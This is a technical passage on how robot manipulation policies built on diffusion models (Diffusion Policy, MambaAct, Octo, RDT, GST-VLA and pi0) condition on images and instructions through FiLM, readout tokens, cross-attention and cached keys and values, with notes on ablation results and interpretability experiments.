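| Stack cube | 99% | 97% |
| Insert peg (3 mm clearance) | 80% | 44% |
| Turn faucet | 59% | 27% |
| Push chair | 60% | 36% |
| Open door | 95% | 79% |
| Reorient pen | 71% | 75% |
| Hammer nail | 17% | 18% |
| Relocate object | 64% | 2% |

FiLM was clearly ahead on five tasks, by 16 to 62 percentage points. Yuan concludes that it helps greatly on difficult tasks and is unnecessary on easy ones. The results for cube stacking and pen reorientation, the two tasks labelled easy, fit this conclusion, but hammering counts as difficult and showed no benefit. Both versions mostly failed at hammering, so the task may be too hard to reveal a difference. The table gives one success rate per cell with no error bars, so gaps of a few points should not be treated as evidence of a difference.

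FiLM differs from direct input in two ways. It multiplies features, and it supplies the observation again in every residual block, whereas direct input supplies it only at the start and later layers must preserve it. FiLM's advantage could therefore come from the repetition alone. Comparing full FiLM with the shift-only version would isolate the effect of multiplication, since both supply the observation to every block.

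### Adding an instruction

The simplest way to give such a policy language is to encode the instruction separately and append the result $\ell$ to the observation vector. The split then gains a third part:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma\\ \beta\end{bmatrix}
= \text{step term} + W_c\,\mathrm{Mish}(c) + W_\ell\,\mathrm{Mish}(\ell).$$

The text term is as fixed as the image term. Changing "pick up the red cup" to "pick up the blue cup" alters the scales and shifts by the same amount in every scene, wherever the cups are, so the instruction can't select the right cup through the FiLM parameters alone. The denoiser has to combine text and image in its own layers, for instance by multiplying a feature that an earlier block has shaped with the image by a scale that depends on the text. Much of the connection between words and objects would then form in activations that change at every denoising step.

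*MambaAct* processes images and text together before denoising, using pi0.5's vision-language backbone. It replaces pi0.5's 311.5-million-parameter action expert with a 29.7-million-parameter one that uses Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention, to pass information along the action chunk. The new expert receives the backbone's tokens through FiLM instead of attending to them.

A compressor shortens the backbone's output to 64 tokens. It averages neighbouring image tokens into 44 tokens and text tokens into 16, and extracts four summary tokens with learned queries. After passing the 64 tokens through another small network, it averages them into a single vector $z$ with 512 entries. A separate network in each of the expert's four blocks maps $z$ to a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\beta$ and a gate $\rho$.

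If $U$ is the output of the Mamba layer and $\tilde H$ the sequence of action features that entered it, the block computes

$$R = \tilde H + \sigma(\rho)\odot\left[(1+\gamma)\odot U + \beta\right],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each gate into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training starts with $\gamma = \beta = 0$ and the gate at 0.2, so the conditioning initially has no effect and the Mamba layer makes only a small contribution.

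Each MambaAct block adds the noise level to the action features before the Mamba layer, as a vector computed from the flow time. Since the flow time never enters $\gamma$, $\beta$ or $\rho$, the policy computes these parameters once and reuses them at all ten denoising steps. Recording them once per chunk therefore captures everything that the images and instruction contribute to the action expert, whereas in Diffusion Policy a researcher has to subtract a step term to find the fixed part of the FiLM parameters.

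MambaAct's parameters are harder to divide by source. They have no separate image and text terms, because image and text tokens interact in the backbone and each block then applies a nonlinear network to $z$. As in Diffusion Policy, the parameters' effect on the action features still changes from step to step.

This narrow interface appears to be enough for the tasks in the paper. MambaAct's denoising took 64.8% less time than the original pi0.5's on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 manipulation tasks, and 58.8% less on a real robot. Mean success on LIBERO rose by 1.08 percentage points over three training seeds. This is better evidence that MambaAct matches pi0.5 than that it improves on it. MambaAct also replaces the attention layers and shrinks the action expert tenfold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FiLM.

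## The readout token in Octo

Octo's denoiser, a small network called the diffusion head, receives all its information about the images and the instruction in a single vector. The backbone, a 12-layer transformer, computes this vector once per action chunk at the position of an extra learned token, the readout token. The diffusion head then does all the denoising.

### From instruction and images to tokens

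T5-base, a pretrained language encoder with 111 million parameters, turns the instruction into 16 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues kept T5 frozen because neither fine-tuning its last two layers nor switching to a larger version improved the policy.

Octo passes each camera image through a few convolutional layers and splits the result into patches, one token per patch. A third-person image gives 256 tokens and a wrist image 64. The image encoder is shallow because Octo's designers wanted most of the computation to happen in the transformer. When they used a ResNet-50 as the encoder instead, the success rate fell from 83% to 70%, a difference of five trials out of 40.

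Octo takes the current images and those from one time step earlier. With both cameras, its input contains 640 image tokens, plus 16 instruction tokens. A training configuration for the small model adds one readout token per time step, and the action comes from the later of the two. Version 1.5 of the released models also repeats the instruction tokens at every time step, according to the *octo-base-1.5* model card from rail-berkeley, the group behind Octo.

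A user can supply a goal image instead of an instruction. The paper describes goal images as having their own patch tokens, but the training configuration stacks the goal image onto the current camera image as extra colour channels before the convolutions. Each image token therefore combines the present scene with the goal before the first attention layer.

### Why the readout token leaves the others unchanged

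Octo's attention mask lets image tokens attend to the instruction and to images from the same or earlier time steps. The readout token can attend to all of these, but no image or instruction token can attend to it.

Write $X^l$ for the image and instruction tokens after $l$ layers, and $r^l$ for the readout token. With a single readout token, each layer computes

$$X^{l+1} = F_l(X^l), \qquad r^{l+1} = G_l(r^l, X^l).$$

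The readout token is missing from the first equation because the mask sets its attention weight to zero, so deleting it would not change any image or instruction activation. In the second equation, the readout token receives information from the other tokens at every layer, so it can receive simple patch features in early layers and more processed ones in later layers. Its final value, $r^{12}$, is the embedding $e$ that goes to the diffusion head.

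The equations also show that $e$ depends on $X^0$ to $X^{11}$ but not on $X^{12}$. The last layer still updates the image tokens, but the action does not depend on the result. Patching the image tokens' final outputs would therefore have no effect on the action, even if the policy relied heavily on the image.

Ghosh and colleagues compare the readout token to the classification token in BERT, an earlier language model. The classification token summarises a whole text in one vector. Unlike the readout token, it also influences the other tokens, because they can attend to it.

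The one-way mask makes Octo easier to extend. Researchers can add a second readout token with its own head, say for a robot with different joints, without changing any existing activation. They can also keep the pretrained weights when adding a camera, but existing tokens can attend to the new image tokens, so their activations change.

Octo 1.5 fixed an off-by-one error in the attention mask, so in earlier checkpoints the readout token may affect the image tokens. Users can test for this by changing the readout token's starting vector and checking whether any image-token activations change. The error can't have made the backbone depend on the denoising step, because the noisy actions never enter the backbone.

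### Inside the diffusion head

The released models predict four actions of seven numbers each: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The noisy chunk $x^k$ therefore has 28 numbers. Ghosh and colleagues note in Octo's code repository that a controller can execute either all four actions or only the first before calling the policy again.

The head is a feed-forward network with three layers of width 256, residual connections and layer normalisation. It runs 20 times per chunk and predicts the noise as $\varepsilon_\theta(x^k, e, k)$. Octo's code joins the three inputs into one long vector, so the head's first linear layer computes

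$$h = W_x\,x^k + W_e\,e + W_t\,t(k) + b,$$

where $t(k)$ is an encoding of the denoising step.

The embedding therefore acts here like the observation in a shift-only FiLM layer. Replacing $e$ with $e'$ shifts $h$ by $W_e(e'-e)$ at every denoising step, and only the later layers make the effect depend on the noisy actions.

The head's width also limits how much of $e$ the head can use. In the 93-million-parameter model, $e$ has 768 dimensions and $h$ has 256, so at least 512 independent directions in $e$ have no effect on the action. This matters for anyone training a probe on $e$. In the 27-million-parameter model, $e$ has 384 dimensions, and at least 128 independent directions have no effect.

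theguy21, in *octo-base-1.5 (PyTorch)*, a conversion of the larger model from JAX to PyTorch, compared the two versions on identical inputs. The readout outputs differed by at most 0.0051 and the noise predictions by at most 0.0056. Researchers who prefer PyTorch can therefore record the conditioning on one side of the interface and the denoiser's output on the other, and expect close to the original values.

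### What follows from a single embedding

Let $\xi$ stand for all the random numbers in a sampling run, meaning the starting noise and the fresh noise that the sampler adds along the way. For images $o$ and instruction $\ell$, the action chunk is

$$A = g(e, \xi), \qquad e = h(o, \ell).$$

The images and the instruction appear only inside $e$. Once $e$ is known, they provide no further information about the action:

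$$p(A \mid o, \ell, e) = p(A \mid e).$$

Two scenes that produced exactly the same $e$ would give the same distribution of actions, and the same action if the random numbers were also the same. This follows from the architecture, so it holds however poorly the model was trained.

Suppose a robot sees a carrot and is instructed to put it on a plate. Before denoising starts, a researcher replaces $e$ with the embedding from a scene with an eggplant and a pot. The policy then outputs the same action it would have produced for the eggplant scene with the same noise, because the carrot image affects the head only through $e$.

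The result of this full swap is certain in advance, so it checks the code but gives no information about what the policy has learned. A researcher learns more by replacing only some directions of $e$, by making the swap at only some of the 20 denoising steps, or by patching image tokens earlier in the backbone and tracing the change through to $e$.

The independence result still allows $e$ to omit parts of the scene. Octo's training loss depends only on the actions, so it doesn't directly reward the backbone for keeping details that don't help predict the next four actions. An object that matters ten seconds later may be represented in the image tokens but not in $e$.

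### Language and vision in the same vector

Octo's $e$ combines image and text information without a separate term for each. In each of the backbone's 12 layers, image tokens attend to the instruction, and the readout token attends to both. In a Diffusion Policy with an added instruction, by contrast, the FiLM parameters have separate image and text terms.

To change only the instruction, a researcher has to run the backbone again with the same images and new text. The resulting difference in $e$ will usually depend on the scene. Two scenes and two instructions are enough to measure how much:

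$$D = \left[e(o_1,\ell_1) - e(o_1,\ell_2)\right] - \left[e(o_2,\ell_1) - e(o_2,\ell_2)\right].$$

If $e$ were the sum of an image term and a text term, $D$ would be zero. For example, one scene might have a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and a second scene might have the cups swapped. Changing "red" to "blue" in the instruction should move the target from left to right in the first scene and from right to left in the second. If the backbone has already computed the named cup's position, the two changes in $e$ will differ and $D$ will not be zero.

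Octo can therefore connect words to objects mostly in activations that stay fixed for the whole chunk. The diffusion head could in principle do some of this too, but only using the information in the readout token, because it has no access to individual patches or words.

### Octo's comparison of three heads

Octo's diffusion head beat squared-error regression and discretised actions overall, but its advantage varied widely across the four tasks, each of which had ten trials.

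| Task | How the user specified it | Diffusion | Squared error | Discretised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on plate | Instruction | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Eggplant in pot | Instruction | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Bread on plate | Goal image | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Spoon on glove | Goal image | 90% | 40% | 40% |

Regression had only one fewer success than diffusion with the carrot, but it failed every time with the bread. The two goal-image tasks also used objects absent from that robot's training data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the effect came from the goal image and how much from the unfamiliar objects.

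Overall, diffusion had 33 successes and regression had 14, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. Regression's lead over discretised actions, 14 to 7, is much less certain. Each head's training signal also shapes the backbone, so each policy learns its own embedding $e$. The results therefore compare whole policies and don't measure how the three heads would perform with the same embedding.

### When a linear head did better

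Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in *Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, where they fine-tuned the small Octo model on ten simulated tasks from RLBench, a manipulation benchmark. They gave Octo images from one third-person camera and had it predict changes in joint position. They compared the diffusion head with a single linear layer and with a feed-forward network (MLP) that had more parameters than the diffusion head.

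| Head | 20 demonstrations per task | 100 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 16.2% | 22.6% |
| MLP | 28.7% | 59.2% |
| Linear | 31.4% | 64.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report fine-tuning each configuration ten times, with 25 trials per task in each run, or 2,500 trials in total. Results varied enough between runs to justify the repetition. With 20 demonstrations, their policy averaged 31.2%, but the average was 18.8% using only the worst run on each task and 49.2% using only the best. That spread is twice the gap between the linear and diffusion heads. They criticise the original Octo experiments for relying on a single training run.

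The diffusion result for 100 demonstrations looks unreliable. Across all ten tasks, it is within 0.4 percentage points of the results that the same paper reports for Diffusion Policy, a different model trained without Octo's weights. Two models would rarely match this closely, so the paper may have reported one set of results for both. The diffusion head's success at opening a drawer also fell from 24% with 20 demonstrations to 5% with 100, which would be odd if both figures came from the same model.

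The results for 20 demonstrations don't have this problem, and there the linear head still did about twice as well. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the diffusion head, since the larger MLP did nearly as well as the linear layer. Several differences from Octo's own experiment could explain the reversal:

- Octo's pretraining predicts movements of the gripper through space. Predicting joint movements instead meant learning a new mapping from $e$ to actions with very little data, and a diffusion head has to learn it at every noise level.
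- RLBench's software generated the demonstrations. They may contain fewer competing ways of doing a task than human demonstrations do, which would remove much of the reason for using diffusion.
- Where Zhang and colleagues specify a loss, it is Octo's default absolute error, whereas Octo's own ablation used squared error. If 60% of demonstrations take the action $+1$ and 40% take $-1$, squared error favours an output of 0.2, which nobody demonstrated. Absolute error favours the median, $+1$, which is a real option.

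The evidence strongly supports a diffusion head for pretraining Octo on a large, varied dataset, but favors a linear head for adapting Octo to a simulated task with 20 demonstrations. Neither study shows that one head is better in general.

The fine-tuning study also tested how much of the model needs to change. Training only the linear head gave 16.4% with 100 demonstrations. Training the shallow image encoder as well raised this to 42.3%, although the transformer stayed frozen and the head still received a single embedding. Training the whole model gave 64.5%. The main problem with the frozen model was therefore the information about the new images that reached $e$, since a single embedding could support much better performance once the earlier layers had adapted.

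### Is one embedding too narrow?

*Dita* (Hou, 2025) argues that a small head conditioned on one embedding is too limited for the variety of robots in the pooled datasets. Dita instead denoises actions inside a large transformer. Noisy action tokens share the sequence with image and instruction tokens, so an action token can attend to a particular part of an image at each denoising step. In Octo, the readout token has to capture the relevant parts of the image before denoising begins.

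Hou also describes Octo's transformer as autoregressive, which is easy to misread. Its attention runs only from later time steps to earlier ones, but the diffusion head produces all four actions together instead of generating them one at a time and feeding them back in.

The objection combines two possible limits on Octo: an embedding that holds too little information and a head too small to use it well. Dita changes both at once, and the two policies also differ in model size and training. A higher success rate for Dita would therefore support its overall design, but it would not show that the single embedding limited Octo.

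Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Octo to uncap a pen with a two-armed robot, using chunks of 64 actions with 14 numbers each. Octo succeeded in eight of ten trials, so a single embedding was enough for this task even though each chunk held 896 numbers. The head's width is a separate limit. If the new head kept the original width of 256, its final linear layer could vary the noise estimate along at most 256 of the 896 directions, however much information $e$ contained. The usual chunk has only 28 numbers, so a width of 256 does not restrict it in this way.

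The comparison between instructions and goal images also suggests that performance depends on the backbone. On one robot, goal images gave a 25% higher success rate than instructions, although the embedding and the head were the same size for both. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a goal image contains more information about how to do the task. They also note that only 56% of the pretraining data has language annotations, so the backbone had less training in turning instructions into a useful $e$.

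A direct test of the objection would vary the size of the embedding and the size of the head separately. The first experiment would train Octo with 1, 4 and 16 readout tokens and pass all of them to the head without averaging. The head's first layer would have to grow to accept the extra inputs, but its width and depth could stay the same. The second would train a wider and deeper head on a single readout token. If extra tokens helped and a larger head did not, the embedding would be the more likely bottleneck.

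## Cross-attention to image and language tokens in RDT

RDT's denoiser receives the image and text tokens themselves rather than a summary of them. In each of its 28 transformer blocks, the action tokens attend either to all the image tokens or to all the text tokens. The denoiser gets close to nine million numbers about the scene and the instruction, compared with 768 for the diffusion head in the larger Octo model.

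### From cameras and instruction to tokens

Each call to RDT takes the current and previous frames from one exterior camera and two wrist cameras, six images in total. RDT pads each image to a square and resizes it to 384 × 384 pixels. SigLIP, an image encoder pretrained to match pictures with captions, then converts the image into patch tokens of 1,152 numbers each. The standard SigLIP model of that width and resolution produces 27 × 27 = 729 tokens per image, or 4,374 for all six.

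RDT encodes the instruction with T5-XXL, a much larger model from the same family as Octo's text encoder. T5-XXL outputs one token of 4,096 numbers per word or word piece. Two small networks, called adaptors, convert the image and text tokens to the denoiser's width of 2,048. The adaptors process each token separately, so every token that reaches the denoiser corresponds to one output of SigLIP or T5.

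Liu and colleagues froze both encoders to save GPU memory and trained only the adaptors and the denoiser. RDT's encoders are therefore the same networks that researchers have already studied outside robotics. This choice is not evidence that frozen features are better for robot control, and freezing the image encoder in Diffusion Policy lowered success considerably.

The features for one observation vary during fine-tuning, even with frozen encoders. The training code jitters the images' colours, corrupts some images, and picks the instruction from the original wording, a simplified version and 100 longer rewrites by GPT-4-Turbo. Collecting a single set of features per observation requires turning off both the image changes and the instruction sampling.

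During training, Liu and colleagues also masked each input independently with a probability of 10%, because they worried that the model would rely on the exterior camera, which shows more of the scene, and neglect the wrist cameras. As a result, the denoiser was trained on some examples with missing inputs, so a researcher can remove the instruction in the same way without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

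### What a block computes

The denoiser works on a sequence of 67 tokens: one for the denoising step, one for the robot's control frequency, one for its current state and 64 for the noisy actions. Call this sequence $X$, and let $C_i$ be the conditioning tokens that block $i$ attends to. RDT's block code, which has a Meta copyright header and builds on Meta's diffusion transformer (DiT), performs three updates in order:

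$$
\begin{aligned}
X &\leftarrow X + \text{SelfAttn}(N(X)),\\
X &\leftarrow X + \text{CrossAttn}(N(X),\, C_i),\\
X &\leftarrow X + \text{FFN}(N(X)).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $N$ is a normalisation that rescales each token, with its own learned weights at each place it appears. In the cross-attention, the queries, keys and values are

$$Q = N(N(X)\,W_Q), \qquad K = N(C_i W_K), \qquad V = C_i W_V,$$

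leaving out the bias terms and the split into 32 attention heads. The noisy actions and the step index enter only through $Q$. The conditioning tokens never attend to anything inside the denoiser, so they don't need a mask to stay fixed.

RDT applies extra normalisation to queries and keys because robot sensors sometimes produce extreme values, which can make attention numerically unstable. When Liu and colleagues removed it and went back to DiT's usual normalisation, the training loss became erratic.

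### Which blocks attend to what

Liu and colleagues call their scheme alternating condition injection. The file that stacks the blocks, available in a third-party copy on Hugging Face, puts the text and image tokens in a two-item list and picks one by whether the block's index is even or odd. Counting from 1, odd-numbered blocks (1 to 27) attend to the text and even-numbered blocks (2 to 28) attend to the images. A comment near the end of the file mentions injecting language at the final layer, but the code below it passes only the token sequence to that layer, so the last conditioning the denoiser receives is from the images in block 28.

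Because of this order, nothing in block 1 depends on the cameras, although its activations change at every denoising step. Patching a text token's input to block 2 has no effect, because block 2 doesn't use text. Block 28 doesn't use text either, so a new instruction can affect it only through changes that earlier blocks have made to the 67 tokens.

RDT encodes the images with SigLIP and the instruction with T5, and the two sets of tokens don't interact before the denoiser. SigLIP's pretraining aligned its image features with the outputs of its own text encoder, which RDT doesn't use. The denoiser therefore has to connect the words "red cup" to a particular image patch through the action, state, frequency and step tokens.

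A small example shows one way the instruction could determine what an action token reads from the image. Suppose a text block updates the token so that its query in the next image block is 2 if the instruction names the red cup and −2 if it names the blue one. The image has two patches, a red cup with key 1 and a blue cup with key −1. Each patch's value is the cup's position, −1 for left and 1 for right. With the red cup on the left and the blue cup on the right, the token receives −0.96 if the instruction names the red cup and 0.96 if it names the blue one. If the cups trade places, both signs flip. In either arrangement, the instruction changes the token's query but leaves the image tokens the same.

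In RDT, the cross-attention query depends partly on the noisy actions and the denoising step, so the denoiser matches the instruction to an object in the image, such as a particular cup, again at each of its five denoising steps. Octo's backbone can do this matching before denoising begins.

The separation makes some experiments easier. In RDT, a researcher can replace the text tokens in one or all of the text blocks without changing any image tokens, whereas changing only the instruction in Octo requires running the backbone again.

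### Why not a single vector?

DiT, the image generator that RDT adapts, conditions on a class label such as "dog". It turns the label into one vector, which it uses to scale and shift normalised features, much as FiLM does. Liu and colleagues argue that images and instructions hold too much information and vary too much in length to be compressed into one token without loss. RDT therefore uses cross-attention, which accepts any number of tokens.

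Liu and colleagues did not test this argument by itself. The nearest evidence is a comparison with Octo, which does compress everything into one embedding. A 166-million-parameter version of RDT succeeded in 10 of 24 trials across three tests: washing an unfamiliar cup, pouring water in an unfamiliar room and pouring a specified amount. Octo's 93-million-parameter model failed all 24. The policies differ in too many ways to attribute this large gap to cross-attention. RDT's parameter count excludes its frozen encoders, and RDT was pretrained on more datasets. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Octo only on demonstrations of the task at hand, because training it on their full dataset didn't converge well enough to use.

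### Why not both kinds of token in every block?

Alternation addresses a different problem, which is that image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues write the share of attention that goes to language as

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{text}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\text{text}} e^{s_j} + \sum_{\text{image}} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$. With 20 text tokens, 4,374 image tokens and equal scores, language would get less than 0.5% of the attention. To reach half, the text tokens would need scores about 5.4 higher than the image tokens' scores, since $\ln(4374/20) \approx 5.4$.

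A trained network could learn such a gap. RDT's attention heads have 64 dimensions, so scores can range from −8 to 8 if the learned scales in the query and key normalisation stay at their starting value of 1. The imbalance therefore makes the instruction easy to neglect, especially early in training, but the network can still learn to use it. When blocks alternate between image and text tokens, the text tokens share all the attention in half of the blocks, however many image tokens there are.

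To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a version in which image and language tokens enter every block together. Both models had to pour water with the left hand until a mug was one-third full, although the training instructions had mentioned only "little", "half" and "full". The alternating model poured the right amount in five of eight trials, and the version without alternation did so in one. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 6% of the time.

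Neither model was pretrained, because the team lacked the compute to pretrain every variant. The result may not hold for the released model, which was trained on far more instructions.

The measure also depends on both following the instruction and being able to pour. In the mirror-image task, pouring with the right hand to two-thirds, the alternating model without pretraining poured the correct amount in only one of eight trials. It managed to pour at all in only two, so most of its failures had little to do with understanding "two-thirds". For the version without alternation, Liu and colleagues report only the correct-amount score, which would also be low if the model dropped the bottle. With pretraining, the alternating model poured the correct amount in six of eight trials on the same task.

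The same experiment tested RDT with a linear output layer in place of its small nonlinear network. On a task where the robot pushes a joystick to make a robot dog walk in a straight line, success fell from 8 to 3 of 25 trials. This result concerns how RDT produces precise actions, not how it receives images and language.

A block could also stop image tokens from drawing attention away from text by attending to each in a separate operation and adding the results. This would work as well as RDT's alternation and let every block use both text and images. Comparing the two designs would show whether alternation itself matters or whether separating the two kinds of token is enough.

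### What runs again without changing

In a copy of the RDT code hosted by D-Robotics, the sampling code takes image and text features that SigLIP and T5 have already computed. It passes them and the robot state through the adaptors once, then starts the denoising loop. An inference script in the same copy loads the two encoders separately from the denoiser. A robot can reuse T5's output until the instruction changes.

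At each denoising step, the code calls the entire denoiser and stores nothing for the next call. Each block multiplies its conditioning tokens by $W_K$ and $W_V$ again, although neither the tokens nor the weights have changed. Over five steps, the 28 blocks compute 140 sets of keys and values, of which only 28 are distinct.

| Component | When the code computes it | Step-independent? |
|---|---|---|
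| T5 text features | Before the loop, reusable for the same instruction | Yes |
| SigLIP image features | Before the loop | Yes |
| Adapted text, image and state tokens | Before the loop | Yes |
| Control-frequency embedding | At every step | Yes |
| Cross-attention keys and values | At every step | Yes |
| Step embedding and adapted noisy actions | At every step | No |
| Cross-attention queries and weights | At every step | No |
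| All 67 tokens after the first self-attention | At every step | No |

Based on the layer sizes, computing keys and values takes about 85% of the multiplications in each denoising step with 4,374 image tokens, because the denoiser's own sequence is only 67 tokens long. Storing the image keys and values after the first step would take about half a gigabyte at 16-bit precision. Reusing them, along with the much smaller text ones, would remove nearly 70% of the denoiser's multiplications per chunk without changing the output beyond rounding error. The percentage of time saved would probably be smaller, because GPUs handle large matrix products efficiently. Liu and colleagues report that RDT produces six chunks per second on the robot's RTX 4090.

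RDT could therefore use a key-value cache without changing its weights, and a researcher would record the same keys and values with or without the cache.

### The state token

The robot's joint angles take a different route from the images. RDT places the state in the same 67-token sequence as the noisy actions, and the self-attention in the block code has no mask. In block 1, the state token $s$ becomes

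$$s^{\text{new}} = s + \sum_{j=1}^{67} w_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is what token $j$ contributes and $w_j$ is its attention weight. The original $s$ is the same at every denoising step, and so are the contributions from the state and frequency tokens. The contributions from the step token and the 64 action tokens change, and so do the weights. The state token is therefore step-dependent from the first self-attention onward, before block 1 has even reached its cross-attention. The same goes for the frequency token. In pi0 a mask prevents this, and the state token stays fixed.

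The state token initially encodes only joint angles, but by block 10 it also contains information from the noisy actions, text and images. If a researcher copies the token from one run into another at that block, a change in the output can't be attributed to the joint angles alone. Replacing the adapted state before block 1, at all five denoising steps, avoids this problem and has exactly the same effect as giving the policy a different robot state.

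RDT uses the same three-layer adaptor for the state and the noisy actions. It writes both in a common format with 128 entries, covering quantities such as joint positions, gripper openings and velocities for many kinds of robot, plus 128 flags that mark which entries the robot uses. The adaptor processes the state once before the denoising loop and the action chunk at every step. Its output therefore depends on the step only when it is processing actions, so knowing which module produced an activation isn't enough to tell whether that activation changes between steps.

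Liu and colleagues gave RDT two frames from each camera but only the current robot state, because they were concerned that a model with access to past states would learn to continue familiar motions and ignore the images.

The code keeps only the output layer's results for the 64 action positions and discards those for the step, frequency and state tokens. The state token can still affect the actions through self-attention in block 28. Changes to it later in that block have no effect on the actions, so patching it there would not show whether RDT uses joint angles.

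### Five estimates of the clean chunk

RDT's denoiser estimates the clean action chunk directly and keeps actions in physical units such as metres and radians, without rescaling them to a standard range for each dataset. A researcher can therefore plot all five estimates as robot movements and look for the step that fixes the choice of left or right hand, with no probe or extra training.

The early estimates are easy to misread because they can average several good options, as in the toy example. A first estimate that puts both hands halfway to a cube may only be an average of reaching with the left hand and reaching with the right, before denoising has settled on one.

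DPM-Solver++, the sampler that lets RDT denoise in five steps, complicates step-by-step experiments. The code uses the multistep version, which by default combines the current estimate with the previous one on most steps. Patching an activation at the second step therefore affects the third update through both the altered noisy chunk and the stored estimate from the second step. The solver's standard form adds no fresh noise, so two runs with the same observation and starting noise should match.

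The starting noise covers all 128 entries of the action format, including those the robot doesn't use. The code sets the unused entries to zero only after the last denoising step, so the adaptor receives them until then. Two runs with the same noise in the entries the robot uses can therefore still differ if the noise in the unused entries differs.

Training covers 1,000 noise levels, and sampling uses five of them. A probe trained on activations from the training code could work well on average over the 1,000 levels but badly at one of the five used in sampling.

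Liu and colleagues also tried classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that compares the denoiser's outputs with and without the conditioning and amplifies the difference. It didn't improve RDT and made the arms unstable, so they left it out. Steering experiments can run into the same problem if strengthening an instruction's influence disrupts the movement without making the robot follow the instruction better.

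### Two cross-attention streams in GST-VLA

*GST-VLA* (Sarowar, Tariq and Kim, 2026) uses separate attention operations in the same layer. It combines a vision-language model with a six-layer action expert. The vision-language model generates about 80 tokens of spatial reasoning, which give the target object's position, a grasp point, distances between objects and a rough path for the gripper. It then generates another set of tokens, $L$, to condition the actions.

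Each layer of the action expert attends to the vision-language model's hidden states $H_{\text{vlm}}$ and to $L$, and adds both results:

$$H \leftarrow H + \text{CrossAttn}(H, H_{\text{vlm}}) + \text{CrossAttn}(H, L).$$

Each cross-attention operation has its own softmax, so a long $H_{\text{vlm}}$ doesn't reduce the attention weights on a short $L$. The vision-language model finishes before the ten denoising steps begin, so both sets of tokens are the same at every step.

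Both of these streams come from a model that has processed images and text together, so they don't separate vision from language as RDT's two inputs do. $L$ also includes the results of the spatial reasoning. Replacing the tokens in one stream would therefore not isolate the effect of the instruction.

Removing the $L$ stream lowered average success across six kinds of simulated task from 83.1% to 80.0%, and training without any spatial reasoning lowered it to 79.2%. Sarowar and colleagues give these averages without error bars, and a three-point gap could be partly chance. Removing $L$ takes away information as well as an attention operation, so the result supports including the reasoning tokens. It doesn't show that two separate streams work better than one merged stream, the comparison relevant to RDT's design.

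The equations in *GST-VLA* also leave it unclear which parts of the action expert change at each denoising step. They initialize $H$ from the robot state alone, and the noisy chunk and the flow time appear only in the final velocity function. If the equations are read literally, all six layers depend only on the observation, and the policy could run them once per chunk. The noisy actions probably join the sequence before the first layer, as they do in RDT, and everything after that changes at each step. Running the expert on two different noisy chunks and comparing $H$ would show which reading is correct.

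## Cached keys and values in pi0

pi0 computes its image and text keys and values once per action chunk and stores them, whereas RDT recomputes them at every denoising step. pi0 takes them from every layer of a vision-language model that processes the images and instruction together. RDT derives them from the final outputs of two separate encoders.

### Two sets of weights in one transformer

pi0 is a single 18-layer transformer with two sets of weights. Image and instruction tokens use the weights from PaliGemma, while the robot state and the noisy actions use the 300-million-parameter action expert. Each set has its own normalisation, feed-forward networks and matrices for queries, keys and values. In every layer, the openpi code computes queries, keys and values for the two groups separately, joins them into one sequence, runs attention over it and splits the result again. The two sets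 of weights interact only in this attention operation, as Black and colleagues note.

An image or instruction token is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a state or action token has 1,024. Keys and values have 256 numbers in both groups. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that this shared size lets the two groups interact. The residual streams differ in size, so a researcher can't add a direction from an image token to an action token.

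The pi0 paper lists 18 attention heads, but the code uses eight, which matches the model width of 2,048 at 256 dimensions per head. All eight heads share one key and one value per token, so other tokens can attend to 512 numbers per token in each layer, 256 for the key and 256 for the value.

Black and colleagues found that giving the state and action tokens their own weights improved performance. The separate weights also reduce the computation needed for denoising, because only the smaller set of weights has to run at each of the ten denoising steps.

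### Three blocks of tokens

pi0's mask divides the sequence into three blocks. Tokens within a block can all attend to each other, and each block can attend to the blocks before it.

| Block | Tokens | Weights | Can attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | Up to 816 | PaliGemma | Images, instruction |
| Robot state | 1 | Action expert | Images, instruction, state |
| Noisy actions | 50 | Action expert | All three blocks |

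The code builds the mask from a list of zeros and ones, in which a 1 starts a new block. A running total of the list gives each token its block number, and a token may attend to any token in its own block or an earlier one. The images and instruction are in block 0, the state is in block 1, and the actions are in block 2.

The image and instruction tokens form the prefix, the part of the sequence that the policy processes first. Black and colleagues block the prefix from attending to later tokens because PaliGemma was not pretrained on such tokens, and they wanted to keep its inputs as close as possible to its pretraining data. This restriction also keeps the prefix's keys and values the same at every denoising step, so the policy can cache them.

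### One call to the policy

With three cameras, pi0 produces a chunk as follows:

1. SigLIP, the image encoder in PaliGemma, turns each 224 × 224 image into 256 tokens. The instruction adds 48 more, including padding, for a total of 816.
2. The prefix runs through all 18 layers with the PaliGemma weights. No state or action token takes part.
3. Each layer's keys and values for the prefix go into the cache, which ends up with about 7.5 million numbers.
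4. The policy draws a chunk of noise and runs the state token and 50 action tokens through the action expert ten times. In each layer, these 51 tokens attend to the cached prefix and, where the mask allows, to each other. After each run, a linear layer converts the action tokens into a velocity, and an Euler step updates the chunk.

On an RTX 4090 graphics card, steps 2 and 3 take 32 of the 73 ms per call, and the ten runs in step 4 take 27 ms. When a mobile robot connected to the card over Wi-Fi, the network added 13 ms.

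One denoising step therefore takes 2.7 ms, about a twelfth of the time for the prefix. Based on the layer sizes, the step needs almost 90 times fewer multiplications than the prefix. The difference in time is smaller because a graphics card works less efficiently on 51 tokens than on 816.

### What the action expert can read

Let $X^l$ be the prefix tokens after layer $l$, $s^l$ the state token and $a^l$ the action tokens. Layer $l$ computes

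$$
\begin{aligned}
K_l,\,V_l &= \text{keys and values of } X^{l-1},\\
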